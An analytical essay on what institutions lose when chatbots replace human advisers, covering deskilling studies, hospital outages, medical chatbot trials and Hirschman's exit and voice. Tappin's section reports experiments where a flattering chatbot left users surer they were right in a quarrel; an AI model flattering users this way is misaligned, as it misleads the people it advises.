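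That looks unlikely in mathematics, because AI can search for new proofs and a computer can check them. It is more plausible for the bureau, because someone has to deal with a housing office to learn how it treats a new rule. Older advisers can pass on such knowledge only if they learned it when they were young, and the rules will have changed since. A chatbot that handled thousands of these cases might detect the pattern before any adviser did, but other bureaus could use that knowledge only if the chatbot's supplier published it.

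## Rare failures and the loss of human skill

The advice bureau's figures so far are for ordinary weeks. Suppose that in one week in twenty, a benefit rule changes overnight or the computers go down. In those weeks the advisers resolve 55 cases, because they can ring the benefits office and work on paper, while the chatbot resolves 10. Over a long period, the chatbot still resolves more cases a week on average (0.95 × 70 + 0.05 × 10 = 67) than the advisers (0.95 × 60 + 0.05 × 55 = 59.75).

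These averages give every case equal weight, but a case in a crisis week may matter more, since a family facing eviction can't wait for the chatbot to work again. If crises come in one week in twenty and a crisis case counts w times as much as an ordinary one, the advisers score 57 + 2.75w and the chatbot scores 66.5 + 0.5w, so the advisers score higher once w exceeds about 4.2. That threshold would be 2 if crises came in one week in ten, and 22 if they came in one week in a hundred. A short trial is a poor way to find out how often crises come. Even if they come in one week in twenty, a twelve-week trial has a 54 percent chance of containing none.

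The bureau could also run the chatbot and keep enough staff as a fallback to resolve 55 cases when it fails. That saves 45 cases in one week in twenty, which is worth 2.25w cases in an average week. The fallback is worthwhile if maintaining it reduces weekly output by less than that, so the limit is a little over two cases a week when w is 1 and nine when w is 4. If the reduction is more than 9.5 cases a week, the bureau should give up either the fallback or the chatbot, because the chatbot adds only 9.5 in ordinary weeks.

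This calculation assumes that advisers who rarely handle a case can still resolve 55 of them in a crisis.

### Recovering quickly and coping with the unforeseen

In 1973 the Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling distinguished "stability", a system's ability to return to its usual state after a disturbance, from "resilience", its ability to absorb disturbance and persist. One of his examples was the spruce budworm, an insect that multiplies every few decades in the forests of eastern Canada and kills most of the mature fir trees. The forest is highly unstable, but its mixture of fir, spruce and birch has persisted through many outbreaks. Researchers in resilience engineering, a branch of safety research that took shape in the 2000s, make a similar distinction for organisations. Woods, for example, lists rebound separately from graceful extensibility.

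Suppose half of the bureau's crises are computer failures and half are sudden rule changes. A contract that obliges the supplier to restore the chatbot within one working day raises the number of cases resolved in a week of computer failure from 10 to 56, which is four-fifths of 70. It does nothing when the rules change, because the restored chatbot gives the same outdated answers. The bureau now resolves an average of 33 cases in a crisis week, and the advisers do better than the chatbot only if w exceeds 8.6. Fast recovery is therefore valuable, and a bureau can contract for it much more easily than for working out what an unfamiliar rule means.

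### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why the people who are supposed to step in when automation fails may be unable to. It describes industrial plants in which a computer runs the process and an operator takes over when something goes wrong. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, which tends to include the hardest tasks. The operator also gets less practice, so someone who used to control the plant smoothly may overcorrect after months of watching a screen. And she has to take over when the plant is behaving strangely and needs more skill than usual.

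Knowledge fades in a similar way. According to Bainbridge, people remember what they use often, and they understand a process by acting on it and seeing the result. Operators who controlled a plant by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly lacks that feel. Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. A plant could therefore work well for years after automation and become fragile only when those operators retired.

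Asking the operator to watch the computer does not solve this. Nobody can keep close watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. If the plant installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operator has no good way to judge whether a particular decision is right. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. A chatbot fails obviously when it goes offline, but not when it explains an outdated rule as fluently as a current one.

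Her remedies require time and money. Operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator, although a simulator cannot prepare them for a fault that nobody has thought of. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the greatest investment in training. For the bureau, working without the chatbot in one ordinary week out of ten would mean about one fewer case a week on average. If this practice kept the advisers at 55 cases in a crisis instead of 30, the gain would be 1.25w, which would outweigh the loss even with w at 1.

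Studies of airline pilots support part of this account. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator in 2014. The pilots' ability to read the instruments and fly by hand was mostly intact, even among those who rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. However, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann tested 126 pilots in 2016 and found weaker manual control among those with little recent practice. They compared different pilots instead of following the same ones over time, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

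Automation can also help in an emergency. Bainbridge cites a 1981 study in which pilots said they planned more deeply under autopilot when the aircraft had an emergency, presumably because the autopilot left them free to think. They said they planned less deeply under autopilot when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal. The autopilot can free pilots to think only while it keeps working. In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots put the aircraft into a stall and did not recover, and all 228 people on board died.

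### Doctors who lose their AI assistant

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648).

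With the AI switched on, the rate was 25.3 percent. A trial comparing days with and without AI in the same months would therefore have shown a gain of about three percentage points from the AI, even though both rates were below the 28.4 percent recorded before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI for this reason. In their own data, however, the difference between 28.4 and 25.3 percent could be due to chance.

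The decline may have other causes. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully. Two centres started with unusually high detection rates, and their rates fell the most, as one would expect if their earlier results were partly luck. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warns against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

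Doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience probably did not forget how to recognise an adenoma in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without the AI. If so, their attention might return within days of a hospital removing the AI altogether, without the retraining that lost knowledge would require.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Norway in which thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. (Mori also worked on the Polish study.) The measure was the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

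| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After allowing for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse after the AI than before it. But the margin of error for the experienced doctors allows a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish fall. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The Norwegian measure also leaves out the smallest growths, which AI is especially good at finding, so it could miss a decline in doctors' ability to spot them.

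The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes another reassuring study, by Okumura and colleagues, which followed doctors at one centre for three years and compared more than 4,700 matched examinations. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas got better even without the AI, and the weaker ones neither improved nor declined. The research team included developers of the AI system. Together, these studies make a large and lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors look unlikely, though a smaller one remains possible.

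### Students who never learn the skill

The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani and colleagues, reports an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without help. During practice, some classes had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some had a tutoring version that gave hints and withheld the answer, and some had only their books and notes.

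The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent but lowered exam scores by 17 percent, from 0.32 to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. The tutoring version raised practice scores by 127 percent and left exam scores about the same. Students who had used the ordinary chatbot did not notice that they had learned less. When asked for an answer, the ordinary chatbot was right only 51 percent of the time, but Bastani and colleagues concluded that the main problem was students relying on it too heavily, not its errors. The exam came straight after practice, so the experiment does not show how much either group remembered months later.

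In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) asked adults to solve fraction problems and gave some participants GPT-5 in a sidebar. They then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. People who had lost the AI solved 57 percent of these, compared with 74 percent for people who had never had it. The comparison was unfair, though, because the researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, and a weak participant could meet that threshold by copying the AI's answers. They excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it. In a replication that tested everyone beforehand, the gap was smaller, at 71 percent for people who had lost the AI and 77 percent for those who had never had it.

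In the replication, participants who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems, and those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent. Participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have been more motivated. A session of about fifteen minutes cannot destroy a skill, and participants earned nothing extra for correct answers. But the setting resembles the start of an outage, when people who were relying on a tool suddenly have to manage without it.

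Other recent studies show that AI's effect on skill depends a lot on how people use it. In a trial by Shen and Tamkin, which Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026) describe in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, software developers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17 percent lower on a later test than those who learned without it, and were not significantly faster. Those who asked the AI to explain concepts, or adapted its suggestions themselves, kept learning. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site. Practice habits typical of relying on AI were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those linked to elite contest teams. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), which reviews such experiments, cautions that they do not by themselves establish lasting skill loss, and cites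 one that found no later decline.

Employers could easily overlook such an effect, if it exists. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that records of AI use show how people apply the skills they already have, but much less about whether newcomers are acquiring those skills.

### Hospitals sent back to paper

Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a hospital's computers and demand money, show what happens when a hospital loses its tools without notice. Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay studied these attacks using records from Medicare, the American public insurance for older people. In the first week of an attack, hospitals treated 17 to 25 percent fewer patients. Of the patients already in hospital when an attack began, about 4 in 100 died there, compared with about 3 in 100 normally. The researchers estimated that the attacks killed 42 to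 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021.

When a hospital's computers fail, neighbouring hospitals take some of its patients. Christian Dameff and colleagues studied two emergency departments that still had working computers when a cyberattack hit a nearby hospital group in San Diego in May 2021. The two departments' daily patient numbers rose by 15 percent, and the median wait went from 21 to 31 minutes. A neighbour can serve as a fallback only if its own systems keep running, which is less likely when both hospitals depend on the same supplier. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted hospitals across the United States on the same day.

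These studies do not separate the effects of lost skill from those of lost information. Even a nurse who is used to paper charts cannot read an allergy record that the attackers have locked, so a hospital needs readable copies of its most important records as well as staff who can work from them. The deaths also do not show that hospitals would be better off without electronic records, because the studies did not measure how many errors those records prevent in ordinary weeks.

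### When more help lowers output

Aouad and colleagues built a model in which a more capable tool can reduce what people produce in the long run, even if it never breaks down. A person's input is x = e + h(s, a), where e is her effort, s is her skill, a is the help she gets from the tool, and h combines skill and help. She works until x reaches a level x\*, beyond which more effort isn't worth it to her. Better help therefore means less effort. Skill grows faster with more effort and decays at a steady rate.

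The following numbers are invented. Being skilled adds 3 units to a person's input, and everyone adds effort until their total input reaches 5. Each of the first five units produces 10, and any further unit produces 5. Unskilled people become skilled at a rate equal to their effort, and skilled people lose their skill at a rate of 1.

| Help from the tool | Output of an unskilled person | Output of a skilled person | Share who are skilled in the long run | Average output |
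|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 83% | 50 |
| 3 | 50 | 55 | 67% | 53 |
| 4 | 50 | 60 | 50% | 55 |
| 5 | 50 | 65 | 0% | 50 |
| 6 | 55 | 70 | 0% | 55 |
| 7 | 60 | 75 | 0% | 60 |

More help never lowers the output of a skilled or an unskilled person. But when help rises from 4 to 5, unskilled people stop making an effort, so nobody replaces the skilled people who lose their skill, and average output falls from 55 to 50. Average output recovers as help increases further, and when help reaches 7, it is higher than it ever was when people had the skill.

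Aouad and colleagues prove that the drop can be arbitrarily large in relative terms, but only if the skill fades quickly and practice matters more to the skill than the extra help matters to output. They expect this for new and advanced skills, but not for basic ones that people hardly forget. A bureau would therefore have more reason to worry about whether its advisers know this year's benefit rules than about whether they can write a letter.

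Advice can also make decisions worse without any loss of skill, as Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) show in *Does AI Help or Harm?* In one of their examples, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient. Treatment is worth 3 to the 10 percent of patients who are severely ill, 1 to the 30 percent who are mildly ill, and −3 to the remaining 60 percent, whom it harms. Without AI, the doctor orders tests first. Her decisions are then worth 0.364 per patient on average, and she spends 0.244 in effort on the tests.

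An AI system then identifies every severely ill patient without error. The doctor treats them, which is worth 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. Two-thirds of the other patients would be harmed by treatment and the rest would gain only a little, so testing them further is no longer worth her effort and she treats none of them. The value of her decisions falls by 17.6 percent, to 0.3, because she now misses every mildly ill patient.

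Whether this counts as harm depends on who bears the cost of testing. Net of that cost, the doctor's result rises from 0.120 to 0.300, and a hospital might use the time she saves to help other patients. Chen and colleagues also prove that advice cannot lower the quality of decisions in this way when there are only two conditions to tell apart. When there are more, they recommend that anyone evaluating an AI system record whether people still order tests and check files after receiving its advice.

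### When a lost skill does no harm

People have given up many skills without regret. Few engineers today can use a slide rule, and if their calculator breaks, they borrow another. If a tool is more reliable than the skill it replaces, preserving the skill may be a waste of time. A specialist quoted by the Science Media Centre summed up this view of the Polish study as "who cares if more cancer is identified". The same specialist also gave the opposing view, that a biased AI system could make its own mistakes on a massive scale if nobody supervised it.

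On average, AI seems to help doctors find more adenomas. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reviews 28 randomised trials with 23,861 patients, in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 20 percent and cut the share of missed adenomas by 55 percent, mostly through very small growths. If hospitals always have AI available and these gains hold up in routine use, patients lose nothing when doctors become worse without it. But in the Polish centres, doctors using AI found adenomas slightly less often than they had before it was introduced.

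A tool's better average is not enough to justify losing the human skill it replaces, because that skill matters only when the tool fails. The chatbot averages 67 cases to the advisers' 59.75, but it leaves 45 more people without help in a crisis week. The engineer can do without the slide rule because a spare calculator rarely breaks at the same time as the first. A second chatbot is a weaker safeguard, since models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Somebody also has to notice when the tool is wrong, and if only people with the old skill can do that, the institution still needs them.

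Human skill does not help, however, when a failure unfolds too fast for anyone to react. Bainbridge held that a plant that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, however much it costs, and that nobody should build the plant if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. A fallback is also not worth preserving if the burden of maintaining it exceeds the harm from the failures. Flying became much safer over the decades in which airlines automated their cockpits, so even a real loss of manual skill may have been small compared with the gain in safety.

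The bureau would have to repeat its calculation as chatbots improve. If a newer one reads a changed rule on the day it comes out and resolves 40 cases in a crisis week, the fallback is worth 0.75w instead of 2.25w. A fallback that means resolving three fewer cases a week is then worthwhile only if w exceeds 4, compared with 1.3 for the old chatbot. If the advisers have also slipped to 40 cases through lack of practice, the bureau gains nothing by keeping them as a fallback.

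## Chatbot advice measured against what it replaces

The advice bureau's chatbot resolves 70 cases where its advisers resolve 60, but many people who ask a chatbot for advice would otherwise have searched the web or given up rather than gone to a bureau. A funder might also compare the chatbot with a properly staffed bureau.

The table shows how much this choice matters. The figures of 60, 70 and 85 are the bureau's, and the others are invented for this table. The last column is for people who use a chatbot alone at home. Only 50 in 100 of them solve their problem, because they leave out facts that an adviser would have asked for.

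| What people would otherwise have used | Problems solved out of 100 | Gain from the bureau's chatbot (70) | Gain from a chatbot at home (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | +50 | +30 |
| A web search | 45 | +25 | +5 |
| The bureau as it is | 60 | +10 | −10 |
| The rebuilt bureau | 85 | −15 | −35 |

In mid-2026 Tappin argued in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial* that a chatbot has an effect only relative to an alternative, just as a new drug can look good against a placebo and useless against the existing treatment. One of his examples is a set of experiments in which people discussed a real quarrel with a chatbot. Those who got a flattering chatbot came away surer that they were in the right than those who got one that did not flatter them. In one experiment, the researchers had told the second chatbot to treat the user as being in the wrong. Without a chatbot, some people might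 have talked to a spouse or a friend, who could flatter them just as much. Tappin says that to learn how chatbots affect society, researchers should compare them with whatever people would otherwise have done.

He adds that widespread adoption can change those alternatives, since the friend you would have phoned may be busy talking to her own chatbot. Similarly, if the bureau's experienced advisers leave and it resolves only 45 cases, using the chatbot at home goes from a loss of 10 cases to a gain of 5, even though the chatbot has not improved.

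### Compared with nothing

Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, encourages patients to use chatbots because care is hard to get and afford. In Riddle's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), he calls chatbot advice "substantially better than nothing" and better than a second cousin's, but he doesn't consider chatbots a replacement for a doctor.

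The best-known trial of a mental health chatbot supports only a comparison with no treatment. In 2025 researchers tested Therabot, which experts had trained for therapy, on people with serious symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. After four weeks, their symptoms had improved more than those of a control group on a waiting list. Tappin explains that being on a waiting list may itself make symptoms worse, so the trial may overstate the benefit even over no treatment. The trial also didn't compare Therabot with human therapists, although a press release from the researchers' university suggested that it rivalled them. The results therefore can't show whether an organisation should replace a staffed service with a chatbot, as an American eating disorder charity tried to do with its helpline in 2023.

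In an experiment on loneliness that Tappin also describes, people spent 15 minutes either talking to GPT-3, talking to an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. GPT-3 and the stranger reduced loneliness by about the same amount, and the other two activities did not reduce it. The experiment had no group that spent the time with friends or family.

Advice can also be worse than nothing if it reassures someone who would otherwise have sought help, such as a patient already on her way to hospital. Riddle reports that when researchers at Mount Sinai in New York gave chatbots written medical scenarios, the chatbots underestimated the urgency of 52 percent of the emergencies. But the study tested scenarios rather than patients, so it cannot show how often such advice stops people from seeking help. OpenAI also objected that the study did not represent how people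 use ChatGPT.

In *We hold AI health advice to a standard we've never applied*, Rowe argues that critics reject AI advice because it might be wrong, yet nobody warns patients away from primary care doctors, who misdiagnose an estimated 10 to 15 percent of cases. He argues that when people turn to a chatbot because they cannot get an appointment, its advice should be compared with having no access to care at all.

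Rowe is right that the mere possibility of error should not rule out either doctors or chatbots. However, the alternative for a patient on a waiting list is usually late care rather than none, and she loses that care if the chatbot persuades her to give up her place. Rowe also cites studies in which AI matched specialists or gave answers that health professionals rated above doctors' answers. Those studies measured AI's performance in tests, which can be very different from how much it helps people at home.

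### Compared with a web search

That difference was large in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine themselves in one or two of ten medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a student's sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in this last group, the control group, used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) website.

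Given the full text of a scenario, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3 percent of the time. People who used the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5 percent of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2 percent of the time. The control group chose the right action about as often as the chatbot users, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the chatbot users' answers contained a relevant condition, a little under half of the control group's did.

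The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69 percent of the conversations. Models alone had scored about 60 percentage points higher than people using them, so about 26 of those points were lost before the model named the condition, and at least 34 between the model's reply and the person's final answer. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the person's first message left out important information. The models also offered about two possible conditions per conversation, only a third of them relevant, and users were poor at picking the right one. Two participants described a brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o in very similar words. It told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The second had not mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which a doctor would have asked about.

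The participants were not ill and earned £2.25 each, so they may have made less effort than real patients would. The scenarios also dealt with common conditions, which the NHS website covers well, so a search might have done worse for a rare disease.

The age of the models is a bigger limitation. The trial ran from August to October 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced all three. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but are not sure their users will do better. More medical knowledge would not help much, because the old models already named a relevant condition 95 percent of the time when they had the facts. A model that asked better questions and gave one clear recommendation could help much more, and newer models may well do that.

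Studies of how people learn about public issues have also found that chatbots and web searches work about equally well. In two experiments that Tappin describes, people explored crime rates and vaccine safety with ChatGPT or with a search engine. Both groups ended up with more accurate beliefs than people who used neither, with no clear difference between the two groups. A later British study found the same with more topics and more advanced chatbots. Chatbots sometimes did as well as or better than material written by experts, such as the World Health Organization's, and sometimes did worse.

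This comparison is also becoming less clear-cut. When Bean and colleagues ran their trial, search engines seldom showed AI summaries. They now often do, so a control group that searches the web is partly using AI too.

### Compared with the human service as it is

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, *The Lancet*, October 2026) tested a newer system built to ask questions. Google's AMIE, which ran on Gemini 2.5 models, interviewed patients of a Boston clinic by text up to five days before an urgent appointment. It asked about their symptoms, summarised what it had understood so they could correct it, and then suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The doctor received the transcript and a summary.

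Among the 98 patients who completed both the chat and the appointment, the final diagnosis matched AMIE's first suggestion for 56 percent, was among its first three for 75 percent, and was among its first seven for 90 percent. Internal medicine specialists, who did not know which plan came from whom, rated AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans about as highly as the doctors' overall, but found the doctors' plans more practical and more cost-effective.

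The comparison was unfair to both sides. The doctors could examine the patients and look at their records, while AMIE could not. But the doctors had usually read AMIE's suggestions before the appointment, and no test confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients, so in some cases it was the doctor's own judgement. Part of the agreement may therefore come from doctors adopting AMIE's suggestions. AMIE's accuracy was still high for the 46 patients whose diagnosis a test had confirmed, though somewhat lower than for the others.

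The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether patients did better than they would have without the chat or with a good questionnaire. A doctor also watched every conversation live and spoke to the patient afterwards. No doctor had to stop a chat, but one patient became anxious after AMIE listed cancer as a possibility, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*. Staff in Therabot's trial also monitored its replies and contacted patients when something went wrong, according to Brodeur and colleagues. Google's parent company paid for the AMIE study, according to Live Well News's *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026).

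In a randomised trial in western China, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*) assigned 2,069 patients at two hospitals to see a specialist either directly or after a few minutes with PreA, a chatbot that took their history and wrote a report for the specialist. Some PreA users had help from staff, which made no difference to the results. Consultations lasted 3.14 minutes for patients who used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes for those who did not use it. Even with the time spent reading reports included, PreA saved specialists about 24 percent of their time per patient. Patients who used PreA also found it easier to communicate with the specialist.

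Specialists rated PreA's reports more than twice as useful for coordinating care as the control group's, but the control reports contained only the patient's age and sex. A comparison with even brief notes by a nurse would have been a harder test. The trial's main measures were time and ratings, not whether patients recovered.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) did measure patients' health. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly gave about half of 103 clinicians at 16 Kenyan clinics an AI system that commented on their notes during consultations. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinician had the AI and for 2.0 percent of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the AI, but the margin of error runs from 45 percent lower to 8 percent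 higher. Clinicians with the AI wrote better notes and more appropriate treatment plans. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit to patients is probably modest.

Good advice often had little effect on these clinicians, as with the British participants. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the AI's most serious warnings and judged 918 at least mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195 cases and partly in another 573.

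### Compared with a properly staffed service

None of these trials compared a chatbot with a better-staffed service. The Chinese hospitals gave an ordinary patient less than five minutes with a specialist, so PreA improved on a very hurried service. Hiring nurses to take histories might have saved the specialists just as much time. That would have cost more, and an overstretched hospital may not be able to find the nurses, but without such a comparison nobody can say which is the better use of the money.

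The closest evidence comes from simulations in which trained actors play the patients. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, AMIE's plans over several visits were at least about as good as those of qualified primary care doctors, and the doctors did not do better in any respect. With real patients in Boston, doctors did better on practicality and cost, so simulations may overstate how well AI performs. Bean and colleagues also found that simulated participants got better results from the same chatbots than real people did.

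A simulation compares AI with a single doctor, but a well-staffed clinic can examine patients, follow them up and get to know them. Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the Royal College of GPs, makes this point about continuity in Hits Radio's report. She wants larger, independent studies to compare such tools with current care before the NHS adopts them.

Trials of legal or benefits advice for the public are hard to find. Tests like the one on Colombian law measure what a model knows, but the British trial shows that this may reveal little about how well people do when they use it. Like a patient, a client with a benefits problem may not know which facts matter, such as her lodger or savings, unless somebody asks. The bureau would learn more from a trial with 100 of its own clients than from any exam score. To compare the chatbot with the rebuilt bureau, the trial would also need to give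 some clients senior advisers and follow-up visits.

### What people would have done otherwise

Which comparison matters most depends on who uses the chatbot. Suppose that a share f of the people who use one at home would otherwise have gone to the bureau. If everyone else would have done nothing, the average gain per 100 users is

30(1 − f) − 10f = 30 − 40f,

which is positive as long as f is below three quarters. If everyone else would have searched the web, the gain is 5 − 15f, and f must be below one third.

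Rowe cites a British survey that gives some idea of f in health care. One in seven people had turned to a chatbot instead of seeing their family doctor, and a quarter of those did so because of waiting times. If a quarter of the bureau's home users would likewise have had no help, and the other three quarters would have gone to the bureau, the gains and losses in the example would cancel out. But people who did not mention waiting times may have had other reasons to avoid a doctor, such as embarrassment, and might not have gone even without a chatbot.

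One in five survey respondents who asked a chatbot about their health decided not to see a professional because of its answer. The figures do not show how many of them needed to. If most had a cold, they saved themselves a trip and left an appointment free for someone else. Xi (2026), summarizing a study by Cotte and colleagues for the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine, reports that an AI symptom checker made patients less uncertain and helped them use health services more appropriately.

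Other people use a chatbot before a visit. Adam Rodman, a hospital doctor at Harvard Medical School who helped lead the AMIE study, told Riddle that just before or after an appointment is a good time to use one, but he advises against using one to judge an emergency. In the Boston study, only two of the 100 patients who finished the chat missed their appointment. One couldn't have her video consultation because she was outside the state, and the other had recovered. AMIE did not seem to put people off seeing a doctor, but these patients already had an appointment and were paid to take part, so they differ from someone who asks a chatbot whether to book one.

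The evidence is weakest for people who have no access to a professional. Rowe cites a report from Anthropic that some users told its chatbot, Claude, that they could not find or afford a professional, but that doesn't show how common this is. Riddle cites OpenAI's count of more than 40 million people a day who ask ChatGPT about health, but the count doesn't show what they would have done without ChatGPT.

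Tappin warns that better data will be hard to get. Records of online activity miss what people do offline, and people often misremember or mispredict their own behaviour. He suggests methods from research on social media, such as time-use diaries and experiments in which people temporarily stop using a service. The bureau could ask everyone who opens the chatbot what they would have done without it, then phone some of them a month later.

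### The clinic after the trial

Even complete evidence about how users fare would not cover what happens to the service. The Chinese trial came closest to measuring this. Specialists who took part saw 28.5 patients per shift, compared with 24.8 for similar colleagues who did not, and their patients waited about as long. Specialists were not randomly assigned, so those who took part may already have been faster. A hospital could use a 15 percent gain to see more people, give difficult cases more time or employ fewer specialists. Each choice would affect the next generation of specialists differently, and the trial ended before the hospitals had to choose.

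The other studies provide even less evidence about the institution. The Kenyan trial enrolled patients for less than three months and compared clinicians who often worked in the same clinics, so a clinic-wide change in hiring or training would have affected both groups. The British participants never dealt with a clinic. None of the studies followed patients who stopped coming, whose complaints might have pushed the service to improve.

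A funder with twenty bureaus could learn more by choosing ten at random to adopt the chatbot and following all twenty for several years. It would have to count both the cases each bureau resolved and the people in each area who got no help. At the end, it could switch the chatbot off for a week and see how many cases the remaining advisers could handle.

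## What departing and complaining users do to a service

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to a failing service by leaving it, which he called exit, or by complaining about it, which he called voice. Managers learn from exit that something is wrong, but from voice they can also learn what it is.

Hirschman developed the idea after seeing the Nigerian state railway lose freight to lorries. It lost even peanuts, which travelled some 800 miles from the north to the ports, a distance that should have favoured trains. The railway did not improve, even though competition should have forced it to. The government covered its losses, so its managers had little to fear from losing customers. The customers who cared most about delays were also the first to switch to lorries, and they then had no reason to press for better trains, as they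 would have had to if there had been no lorries.

### Who leaves for a chatbot

Applied to chatbot advice, the argument needs four premises.

1. The people best able to complain leave the service first.
2. Their complaints used to improve it.
3. Funders respond to complaints.
4. The people who stay end up worse off.

Suppose that 10 of the advice bureau's 100 weekly clients are confident writers. The bureau fails to help 4 of them, and 2 of those 4 complain. It also fails 36 of the other 90, and 2 of those 36 complain. The confident writers then switch to a free chatbot at home. The bureau still resolves 60 percent of the cases it takes on, but complaints fall from four a week to two, and a funder who counts complaints would think the service had improved.

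Surveys of American patients partly support the first premise. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* found in June 2026 that 44 percent of college graduates used chatbots for health, compared with 23 percent of people with at most a high school education. The figures were 48 percent for people with high incomes and 28 percent for those with low incomes. But people who use chatbots instead of asking a doctor some questions may still see one. In the same survey, 22 percent of all adults used a chatbot to learn more about a diagnosis from their doctor. A Gallup report described in TechTarget's *73% of patients ask docs for health info* found that nearly three quarters of adults still turned to doctors for medical information and 16 percent to AI chatbots.

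According to Medical Economics (2026), 42 percent of adults who used AI for advice on physical health did not follow up with a clinician, and for mental health the figure was 58 percent. Many of them may not have needed to. Scientific American suggests that chatbots are most likely to replace professional advice for people who have no insurance or face long waits. These people had little care to leave. So although the most educated and prosperous patients use chatbots most, they may not be the ones who leave professional care.

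### Chatbot use as an unheard complaint

Robert Shpiner, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, published a commentary called "Why patients ask the chatbot first" in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in July 2026. Patient Care Online's *Rethinking the Physician Response to Patient AI Use, With Robert Shpiner, MD* (2026) quotes his main point: "The attraction is not that the tool is wise but that it is available." He argues that warnings about wrong answers are correct but do not explain why patients ask a chatbot. In an interview with the same site, he blames 15-minute appointments and telephone menus that end with an offer to see a doctor in a week.

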